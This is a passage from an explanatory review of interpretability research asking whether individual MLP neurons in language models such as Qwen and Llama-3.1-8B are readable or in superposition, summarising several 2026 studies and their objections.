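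In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder latents.

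inneratom-ai objects that Tigges and colleagues left one block untouched, the shared expert that runs on every token. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if one ranks them all together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before the neurons receive them.

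None of these measurements of Qwen neurons rules out superposition. They count against the narrower claim that neurons are uninterpretable.

Shone and Dunlap's study for Anthropic bears more directly on how neurons compute. They examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John", but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

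They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is hard to reconcile with the shared neurons of the 2022 toy network, where a neuron that served features A and B sent a signal to both outputs whenever either was active, and other neurons cancelled the error. If language models computed this way throughout, the samples should often show neurons adding two unrelated concepts, unless the second is usually too faint to detect.

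Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise. Correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. On this view, neurons can be readable even if the residual stream is in superposition.

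In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream could hold more features than it has dimensions. Each of the model's 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, and they all write into the same 4,096 dimensions, which makes 112 output directions per dimension. Many neurons may write the same concept, so there could be far fewer distinct features than neurons. But the features would still outnumber the dimensions if even one neuron in a hundred wrote a feature that no other neuron writes.
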